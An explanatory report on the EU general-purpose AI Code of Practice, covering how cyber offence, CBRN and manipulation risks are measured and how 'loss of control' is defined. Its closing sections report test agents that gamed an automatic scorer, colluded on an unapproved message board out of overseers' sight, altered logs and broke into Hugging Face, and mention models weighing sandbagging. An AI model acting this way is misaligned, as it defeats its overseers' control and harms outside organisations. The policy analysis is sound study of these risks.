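A provider must normally give the AI Office its Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the full report may arrive up to 15 business days later, but the provider must submit an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the justification for release.

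Measure 7.6 requires an updated report, based on a new full assessment, when the provider has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has been materially undermined. The cause might be a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or research showing that the original tests were unreliable. If the provider plans a change to the model that would have this effect, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Otherwise it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish it, which the Code doesn't define.

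Monitoring after release can also show that an assessment is out of date. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that, at a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways of using data on how people use a model. If many users of a chatbot began asking it to scan hospital networks for flaws, for instance, the provider might have to revise its assumption that 20 gangs a year would try.

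A provider must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk the provider has identified.

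## How are cyber offence, weapons and manipulation risks specified and measured?

Three of the Code's compulsory categories concern what people could do with a model's help, or what a model could lead people to believe. Cyber offence is the easiest of the three to test, because a model can attack a simulated computer network without hurting anyone. Testers cannot run an equivalent experiment for weapons, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. For manipulation, researchers can measure how much a conversation changes people's minds, but not whether the change was illegitimate.

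A signatory has to assess all three categories even if its model fails every test. The definitions in Appendix 1.4 determine which harm it must estimate and which test results are relevant.

### What counts as cyber offence

The Code, as published by the European Commission, defines cyber offence as risks from enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including attacks on critical infrastructure. A model can contribute by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by significantly increasing the impact of offensive operations. The Code's examples include automatically finding vulnerabilities and writing code that exploits them.

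The Code doesn't define "large-scale", "sophisticated" or "significantly". On a strict reading, an attack must be both large-scale and sophisticated, so a provider could argue that the definition excludes a million identical phishing emails, which are crude, and a single ingenious break-in at a ministry, which is small. The definition's second sentence weakens that argument because it refers to offensive cyber operations in general.

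The glossary does describe one kind of attacker in numbers, though for a different purpose. Providers must protect their models against outsiders comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on an operation. A provider could use this description to define "sophisticated", so that its model would exceed the threshold if it let a few amateurs do what such a team can do. The Code does not require this interpretation, but it would at least make the term testable.

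The most direct evidence that a model lowers the barriers to cyberattacks would come from people with little hacking experience attempting the same attacks with and without it. Most published tests instead measure what a model can do alone, which is still informative because a user's lack of skill hardly matters if the model needs no help. But the cyber offence category is about enabling attackers. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, no criminal was using them, so that incident fits loss of control better.

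### Challenge tasks

The simplest hacking tests are small puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must exploit a weakness that testers have planted in a program or website to obtain a hidden piece of text. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has 95 narrow tasks of this sort at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

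AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* converts such results into a measure of time. The institute estimates how long a human expert would need for each task, then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The earlier estimate implies almost a threefold increase each year, and the later one almost a sixfold increase.

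Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, and AISI could no longer tell by how much. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI had limited how much text the models could process. Without the limit, success rates were too high for the calculation to work. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, so AISI can't use the suite to distinguish a model that could manage 20 hours of work from one that could manage 200.

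Anthropic has stopped running Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, because the results no longer capture changes in its models' abilities. A provider that used such a suite to define a risk tier would know that its model had passed the tier, but not by how much.

### Simulated networks

Real attackers have to combine many steps across several computers, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. Its range The Last Ones requires 32 steps and would take human experts around 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Models completed it for the first time in spring 2026, and AISI's hardest range lasted only until the autumn:

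| Range | Network | Results in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weak defences | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts in April, 6 of 10 with a newer version by May |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 with the newer version |
| Zero Energy | Company with strong security controls | GPT-5.6 Sol: none; GPT-6 Astra: 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

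Zero Energy differs from the earlier ranges because its builders didn't plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found routes nobody had planted. The task was to obtain an administrator's scrambled password, starting without login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

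Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The forecast was wrong, even though AISI's specialists had designed the test and were predicting only months ahead. This matters for the Code, which requires providers to estimate when their models will reach the next risk tier.

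The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one important Windows protection was switched off. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* explains that a configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. But AISI thinks that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results.

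Twelve successes in 12 attempts suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is at least about 74%. But all 12 attempts were against the same network, so they are weak evidence of how many other networks it could breach. At $168 each, attacks on 1,000 companies would cost $168,000, far less than the EUR 1 million budget in the Code's glossary. How many would succeed, and so whether they would amount to a "large-scale" attack, depends on how well the companies defend themselves. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

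Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, Help Net Security reports. But he said the result didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

### Finding real flaws

Other tests use real software. Anthropic ran three on Mythos 5, with safeguards off, for its June *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks. CyberGym contains 1,507 tasks in which the model must trigger a known flaw from a general description. OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic's own test, has about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, and the model gets no clue about the flaw. ExploitBench starts with 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and measures how far a model gets towards taking control.

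| Model | CyberGym: flaws reproduced | OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model could at least write to memory | ExploitBench: share of stages completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 32.4% | 78% |
| Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 31.1% | 69% |
| Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 18.2% | 40% |

Mythos 5 scores only slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on CyberGym, but almost twice as high on ExploitBench. CyberGym tests a skill that both models have nearly mastered, whereas ExploitBench also tests the later and harder stages of an attack. A provider could therefore honestly describe Mythos 5 as either a small or a large improvement, depending on which benchmark it chose.

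Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers but still added safeguards. The higher tier is for models that carry out whole operations alone and develop new techniques. GPT-6.2 Astra's performance on Zero Energy comes close to that description, and OpenAI classes both Astra models at the critical level of its own framework, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

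The risk also depends on which version of a model attackers can reach. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model released in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for vetted organisations. In the June tests, the safeguards on Fable 5 flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench attempts, though on average only after 27 turns. The Code requires providers to consider both versions, because someone might steal the less protected one or bypass the safeguards.

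### Why the same score can mean more or less danger

Defenders need to find software flaws as much as attackers do. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities in November 2026. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, has worked with successive Claude models all year and reports that each round has left fewer and subtler bugs to find.

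Test scores don't measure whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. If Mozilla fixes a flaw before criminals learn of it, and people install the update, the model has made the browser safer. But criminals can also study the fix and attack organisations that take months to install it. The NCSC therefore recommends fixing vulnerabilities within hours rather than days. It also expects freely downloadable models to have abilities like Astra's during 2027, because they have been four to six months behind the leading models.

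The Code lists the balance between offence and defence as a source of risk, so a provider should take these developments into account. Actual attacks provide further evidence. Engadget reports that an AI-powered hack took some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions offline for days. But to show that a model had significantly lowered the barriers to such an attack, an investigator would also have to establish what the attackers could have done without it.

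### What counts as a CBRN risk

The CBRN category covers risks from enabling chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear "attacks or accidents". As with cyber offence, a model can contribute by significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the potential impact. The definition covers every stage from designing a weapon to using it. Unlike California's SB 53, it sets no minimum number of casualties. Because it includes accidents, it can also cover harm caused by a careless but well-meaning researcher.

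The word "significantly" is again undefined. Anthropic sets two thresholds that roughly match the Code's wording. A model reaches CB-1 if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

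Evidence that a model had crossed the Code's line would include beginners using it to complete difficult practical steps that they couldn't complete without it. It might also include trained scientists using it to achieve something that previously required a world-leading specialist. A high score on biology questions is much weaker evidence. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) found that expert virologists with internet access correctly answered about 22% of difficult laboratory questions in their own specialities, compared with about 44% for OpenAI's o3. But the test doesn't measure whether a model would help a terrorist with the delicate manual work an attack would require, done over weeks without anyone noticing.

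### How uplift studies work

An uplift study directly tests how a model affects people's performance. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups and give both the same task. One group can use the internet, and the other can also use the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference. If a model raises the success rate from 1% to 3%, it triples the rate but adds only two percentage points. Raising the rate from 40% to 60% multiplies it by only 1.5 but adds 20 points. The Code doesn't specify which measure to use when interpreting "significantly". The difference is more useful for estimating harm, because multiplying it by the number of people who might try gives the number of additional successes.

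*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial of this kind. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted harmless tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to models completed the core series of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Access to models made no detectable difference to this main result.

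The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues estimated from all the results that models increased success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models reduced success, to 2.62.

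Because so few people finished the series, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If models had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would still have missed the difference roughly 70% of the time. The trial is good evidence that models from mid-2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it is weak evidence about smaller effects and even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026.

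### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic's tests in June 2026 used a newer model and more experienced participants, but far fewer of them. In a trial on new chemical agents, seven chemists with doctorates used Mythos 5 and three had only the internet. Graders rated the uplift as mostly moderate, and Anthropic called the advantage over the control group significant. With groups this small, chance can easily produce a large gap. For example, if five of seven people succeeded with a model and one of three succeeded without it, a gap at least that large would occur about a third of the time even if the model made no difference.

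In another exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. The task stood in for weapons research because it was harmless but required similar scientific skill. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams produced better plans than all the specialist teams, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

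Non-specialists may have taken the top two places by chance, which would happen one time in five if all six teams were equally good. The result would be striking if it held up in a larger study. No team worked without the model, so the study did not measure the time saved. Graders estimated that plans of this kind would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without the model, instead of 16 hours.

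Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". It applied stronger biological safeguards to the public version anyway. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reached the same conclusion with "some uncertainty".

In November, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 with two new scenarios of 16 participants each, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen participants in one scenario and 14 in the other said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The tasks were different from those used for Mythos 5, so this estimate doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 saved less time.

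Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 but objected that Anthropic hadn't explained what result would have put it above. He also doubted that the method would reveal a sudden jump in advance. The objection matters because the Code requires measurable tiers. A description such as "functionally substitute for scarce human expertise" becomes measurable only once the provider decides how many teams must match the experts, on which tasks and by how much.

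### Why secrecy limits the tests

Much of the knowledge needed to judge a dangerous answer is secret, especially for nuclear weapons. US law treats information about their design as classified from the moment it exists, even if a private person or a computer produces it. A company therefore can't simply write realistic questions and publish the correct answers, and most of its staff couldn't legally see those answers.

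Anthropic's June report has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on radiological or nuclear ones. The company has worked on nuclear risks with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which has the necessary experts and clearances. In 2025 the agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could share, and together they built a filter to separate worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The filter was 96% accurate in early tests, but this figure doesn't show how much the model would help someone if the filter weren't there.

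The Code allows for secrecy by accepting "proxy evaluations for classified materials". A proxy is a harmless task that requires the same skills as the classified one, such as a civil engineering calculation that resembles one from weapons design. Outsiders can check the proxy test, but someone with access to the classified material still has to confirm that the two tasks are similar enough. The AI Office could have to rely on a provider or a foreign government for that confirmation in the most dangerous part of the category.

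Biology has less formal secrecy, but testers still withhold details that might help an attacker, which makes their tests harder for other researchers to repeat. A model's behaviour can also distort the results. Anthropic's uplift trials used a version of Mythos 5 with its safeguards removed, but the model still sometimes considered refusing a task or doing it badly. The company judged that this had little effect on its conclusions.

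### What counts as harmful manipulation

Harmful manipulation is the hardest of the three categories to define. The Code defines it as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. The definition emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

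"Distortion" implies that there is an undistorted belief to compare with. There is one for whether a vaccine works, but not for whether taxes should rise, a question on which people change their minds for both good and bad reasons. Because the Code includes "persuasion" as well as "deception", even accurate arguments might count as manipulation. For example, a health ministry that uses a chatbot to encourage vaccination is strategically changing the behaviour of a large population, though few people would call this distortion.

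The word "strategic" seems to require a plan, but a chatbot could mislead millions of people simply because its developer trained it to be agreeable, without anyone intending the result. The Code also doesn't say how large a "large population" must be or who counts as a high-stakes decision-maker. A central banker presumably does, but a hospital manager might not.

The AI Act's ban on manipulative AI systems has a more detailed test. It applies to systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The person must also make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A provider could use these conditions to interpret "distortion". It would then need evidence that its model changed important decisions on a large scale by weakening people's judgement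 and not just by giving them better arguments.

### What persuasion experiments show

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 people in the UK discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. The researchers measured how much participants' views changed and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

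Training models to persuade increased their persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Adapting arguments to the individual made much less difference, usually under one percentage point. The most persuasive methods worked mainly by putting more information into the conversation, but they also made the models less accurate.

This loss of accuracy offers a possible but unreliable way to distinguish persuasion from distortion. A provider could measure both how far its model changes people's views and how many false claims the model makes. But someone can mislead people with carefully chosen true facts, or persuade them of something true with a mistaken statistic.

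The weak effect of personalisation is also hard to reconcile with the Code's emphasis on it, though other research found a stronger effect. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports debates among 900 people in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents when it had basic personal details about the person it was debating. Providers therefore don't have a settled estimate on which to base a risk tier.

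Hackenburg and colleagues' findings raise a further legal difficulty, because specialised training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. If that is generally true, manipulation may not be a risk specific to the most advanced models. The main reason the drafters gave for removing discrimination from the compulsory list was that it wasn't specific to those models. They could reply that long, hard-to-detect campaigns run by autonomous agents need frontier capabilities, but the experiments didn't test such campaigns.

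Persuasion can also do good. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people talk with GPT-4 Turbo about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief in it fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A provider that made its model incapable of changing anyone's mind would also remove this benefit.

### From the laboratory to an election

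People in an experiment are paid to talk to a chatbot about politics, but most voters would never start such a conversation, and they also hear from friends, journalists and rival campaigns. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of ten million voters talked to a political chatbot and 5% of them changed their vote, that would change 5,000 votes. An advertisement that reached eight million people and changed only 0.1% of their votes would change 8,000.

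*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen et al., 2025) considers both how persuasive chatbots are and what it costs to reach voters. In experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people had been exposed to them. Including the cost of reaching voters, the paper estimates that a chatbot campaign would cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, compared with about $100 for traditional methods. It also finds that traditional methods are much easier to scale up.

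The choice of baseline largely determines the conclusion. A chatbot has a clear effect compared with no message at all, but may offer only a modest saving compared with a good advertisement. The Code refers to "significantly enhancing" capabilities but doesn't specify a baseline, and companies have not agreed on one.

### How companies and the AI Office approach it

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and planned to address the risk instead through rules on its models' behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm. Anthropic tests whether its models will run influence campaigns, but its June report covers these tests under the safety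 of AI agents, separately from the thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks.

Restricting use and investigating misuse can reduce manipulation, but neither measures a model's ability to manipulate people. All three companies have signed the Code, which requires a measurable capability tier for manipulation too. Google DeepMind's approach comes closest to meeting that requirement, though words like "substantially" and "severe" leave it with the same problem as the Code.

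The Signatory Taskforce, where the AI Office meets signatory companies, also discussed harmful manipulation on 27 March 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* points out that data on real-world use could complement tests before release. Such data would be especially useful for manipulation, because a provider can see how many people discuss politics with its chatbot and look for networks of accounts that produce propaganda. But it usually can't see whether anyone later voted differently, and searching private conversations for signs of political influence would create a serious privacy problem.

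### Does a test result settle whether the category applies?

Legally, the categories apply whatever the result, so the more difficult question is whether a result can show that a model poses the danger the category describes. The tests leave a different gap in each case:

| Category | What testers can observe | What they still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Whether a model can break into a test network or exploit real software | Whether attackers could use it successfully against many defended networks |
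| CBRN | Whether people know more, plan better or complete harmless laboratory tasks | Whether this would carry someone all the way to a working weapon |
| Harmful manipulation | Whether people's stated views change after a conversation | Whether the change is a distortion, and whether it would happen on a large scale |

In cyber offence, a strong test result is close to conclusive evidence that a model has dangerous capabilities. After Zero Energy, OpenAI could hardly argue that GPT-6.2 Astra was incapable of sophisticated attacks, although it could still argue that its safeguards kept criminals from using this ability. A weak result is much less conclusive, since a better prompt or a larger budget might reverse it. More realistic cyber ranges, with active defenders, would narrow the remaining gap between tests and real attacks.

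Larger trials could do the same for CBRN, except for the final steps, which nobody can ethically test. The provider and the AI Office will therefore have to decide how much help is unacceptable before anyone has proof that this much help is enough for someone to succeed. Better measurement could not settle the question for manipulation. Even if an experiment established exactly how many people a model persuaded and how long the effect lasted, the provider and the AI Office would still disagree about whether persuading them was wrong.

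## What does the Code mean by loss of control?

Loss of control is the fourth compulsory category of risk. The final Code defines it as risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition does not specify which humans must lose the ability, for how long, or whether any harm has to follow. These questions became practical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

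### How the wording changed

The drafters rewrote the definition in every version:

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people lose | The ability to control | The ability to oversee and control | The ability to oversee and control | The ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down |
| Which models | "Powerful autonomous" ones | "Powerful autonomous" ones | "Autonomous" ones | Any model with systemic risk |
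| What may follow | Not stated | Threats to public safety, or other systemic risks | Large-scale threats to safety or security, or other systemic risks | Not stated |

The first draft covered loss of control in a single line. The words "powerful" and "autonomous" in that line both narrowed the category, but the drafters defined neither. A provider could have argued that a chatbot answering one question at a time wasn't autonomous, even if its customers were building agents on the same model.

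The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* renamed the category "loss of human oversight" and expanded it to cover oversight as well as control. Staff may have one without the other. They may see a model misbehaving but be unable to stop it, or be able to shut it down but not know that they need to. The draft also added examples, including models that evade oversight or tend to "deceive", and moved automated AI research into the category.

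The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* restored the old name because stakeholders had found it clearer, but kept the reference to oversight. It added self-replication, self-improvement and resistance to changes in a model's goals to the list of worrying capabilities and tendencies. It also described how a loss of control might begin, for instance if a technical failure occurred or someone deliberately modified the model.

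The final definition is broader in that it no longer requires an autonomous model or a large-scale threat, and it adds power-seeking to the possible causes. It is also narrower, because the drafters removed "oversee", so a failure to notice what a model is doing no longer clearly counts as loss of control by itself. The ability to evade oversight remains only on the Code's general list of risk sources.

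The drafters also changed the role of the examples. In the third draft, the category "includes" capabilities such as deception, but in the final text the risk "may emerge from" them. A provider that finds its model can deceive people has therefore found only a possible cause of the risk. Technical failures and deliberate modification are no longer among the examples, but "may" suggests that the list isn't complete, so an off switch that fails because of an ordinary software bug should still count.

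### Whose control, and how reliable?

The meaning of "humans" matters most for models that anyone can download. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it can't switch off other people's copies. If "humans" means the provider, every such release is a loss of control. The word more plausibly means whoever runs each copy, especially since the Code lists release strategies separately as a source of risk. But on that reading, a stolen model that obeys the thieves is still under human control. The Code deals with theft mainly through its security requirements. These also cover a model that copies itself out of secure storage, which the glossary classes as an "insider threat", so such an escape could be both a security breach and a loss of control.

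The "or" in "direct, modify, or shut down" is also ambiguous. It could mean that people must lose all three abilities, just as a person who has lost the ability to read or write can usually do neither. On that reading, a model with a working off switch would never count as out of control, however much damage it did before anyone used the switch. The Code's preamble calls for "purposive interpretation", and the purpose here is to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so losing any one of the three abilities should be enough.

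The Code sets no numerical threshold for "reliably". If a company has to stop 1,000 agents a day and its stop command works 99.9% of the time, about one agent a day will keep running. That is probably reliable enough if the agents draft emails, but not if they operate a power grid. "Direct" is even harder to apply literally, because every language model sometimes ignores an instruction. Strictly speaking, a chatbot that writes 150 words when the user asked for 100 is not reliably under direction.

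The Code has a rule for such doubts. In the text published by the European Commission, signatories recognise that they should interpret the list of risks in good faith, in light of the probability and severity of harm and the definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65). That excludes the chatbot that writes too much, because the failure is common but almost harmless, and it isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, since weaker models have it too.

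The same rule makes it hard to exclude a loss of control just because it was brief or local. An agent that ignored a stop command for ten minutes might do serious damage if it had access to a large bank's payment system. A temporary loss can also qualify, because irreversibility isn't one of the Code's essential characteristics of systemic risk. Harm only has to be possible. Article 3(65) also partly restores the scale requirement that the drafters deleted, because it requires a significant impact on the EU market.

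The rule works much less well for the gravest scenarios, because it settles doubts about the Code's wording by referring to a quantity that is itself uncertain in those cases. Nobody has a good estimate of the probability that a model will permanently escape human control, and two providers could honestly give figures that differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Other ways to define it

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, reviewed existing definitions for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and found no consensus. They worried that vague definitions would lead people to raise false alarms over minor failures and to miss real warning signs. Their solution was to sort events by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). This gives three degrees:

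- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain. It falls below the economic damage that US agencies use to identify national-level emergencies.
- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

Stix and colleagues also compared the Code with the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. In the 2025 edition, "loss of control" applies only to cases with no clear path to regaining control. The Code doesn't include this condition. According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), the 2026 edition still describes AI systems operating outside human control.

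Chin and colleagues objected that most definitions of loss of control never explain what control is. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. To be in control, a person or group must be able to choose and revise its goals, and must have a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It also needs enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and the parts of its organisation must pursue compatible goals. Control is relative to a particular person or group and to a particular level, so a company may lose control of one project but keep control of its business. People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, because an AI system has disrupted something they depend on.

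Two invented cases show how much these definitions differ. In one, a copy of a model runs on outside servers for three days and causes EUR 2 million in damage before its developer deletes it. In the other, a country's hospitals rely on a model that follows instructions to schedule drug deliveries. The schedules get steadily worse, but switching the model off would stop deliveries for weeks.

| Definition | Escaped copy | Hospital model |
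|---|---|---|
| The Code | Loss of control, though perhaps too small to be systemic | Not on a literal reading, because people can still direct it and shut it down |
| Stix and colleagues | Deviation | Depends on how much harm follows and how hard it is to stop |
| International AI Safety Report (2025) | No, because the developer regained control | No, because the model operates under human control |
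| Chin and colleagues | The developer lost control of the copy but not of its business | The hospitals are losing control, because they can't reliably achieve their goal of treating patients |

The hospital case shows a gap in the Code's definition. People have little control over a system if switching it off would do too much harm. A regulator could argue that "ability" means practical ability, but the definition's examples all involve models that misbehave or improve themselves, and none involves dependence on models that obey. The approach of Chin and colleagues easily covers the case, but it would be too broad for a compulsory category. They say that loss of control in their sense has long existed and doesn't require advanced AI, so much of it couldn't be specific to high-impact capabilities.

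### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which models try to turn software flaws into working attacks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what investigators from the AI evaluation organisation METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found in the agents' records. The investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July.

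On 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible to solve legitimately set up a message board that nobody at OpenAI had approved. More than 50 agents posted on it within a few hours. Eventually, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used the board to help one another cheat. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents took part.

The agents most often joined to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Some were looking for solutions to their tasks, and others for login details or shared computing infrastructure. They also tried to make their cheating look legitimate and altered some activity logs. But the investigators found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, and roughly 5% from GPT-5.6 Sol.

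Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it, according to a timeline by the programmer Simon Willison. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. It later reported that agents had used unapproved message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure had continued after 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs of models breaking out of their test environments. The agents had also entered other organisations' systems.

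OpenAI argues in its technical report, as a partial defence, that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the activity as unsafe. The investigators did not check this claim. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and the full extent of the breach.

### Cyber offence, loss of control, both or neither?

*OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident". The label fits what the agents did, but loss of control better describes what went wrong. OpenAI wanted isolated agents to take a test, and hundreds of them attacked another company instead. They were trying to score well, which could count as following instructions, but directing a model includes setting limits on how it pursues a goal. The first cause of loss of control listed in the Code's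 definition is "misalignment with human intent or values".

Under the Code, agents can be out of control without wanting power or freedom. The July agents fit a pattern that METR (2026) had described before the break-in. Its report found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

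It is less clear whether OpenAI also lost the ability to shut the agents down. Greenblatt's summary mentions no attempt to resist a shutdown or retraining. OpenAI's main problem seems to have been that it didn't realise in time that there was something to stop. The second and third drafts would have covered this directly as an inability to oversee the model. Under the final text, a regulator would have to argue that people can't "reliably" shut down a model when they don't know what it is doing. That the incident was a loss of control is easier to argue using Chin and colleagues' account, which includes failed sensing as one of the ways to lose control.

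The incident is also evidence about cyber offence. The word "enabling" in that definition suggests a human attacker, but nothing else in it requires one. OpenAI concluded that, without sufficient safeguards, its models can find and exploit weaknesses across multiple computer systems. A provider should therefore use the incident both in its cyber offence assessment, to judge what criminals could do with such a model, and in its loss-of-control assessment, to judge whether the model might attack someone again without being told to. Restricting access to trusted customers would help stop criminals from using the model, but it wouldn't have prevented an attack that began inside OpenAI.

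Legally, however, the break-in may not have been a systemic risk that materialised. The Code's categories describe risks that providers must assess, and an event doesn't breach the Code just because it matches one. The known damage may also be too small to count as a significant impact on the EU market. Stix and colleagues would probably call the break-in a deviation unless its full costs turn out to be very large. It falls outside the 2025 International AI Safety Report's definition if OpenAI has regained control.

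The Act's duties may also not have applied to the main model. They cover models that a provider places on the EU market, and OpenAI may only have tested this one internally. The drafters had noticed this gap, and in the third draft they asked signatories to consider telling the AI Office about powerful models in "significant internal use", even if the company didn't intend to sell them in the EU.

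OpenAI still can't ignore the incident when it assesses the models it does sell. Signatories must take into account serious incidents and near misses (situations where a serious incident could have happened but didn't) involving similar models. A scenario in which agents cooperate to attack an outside company is now difficult to leave out of a loss-of-control assessment. Whether OpenAI had to report the break-in depends on the Act's definition of a serious incident.

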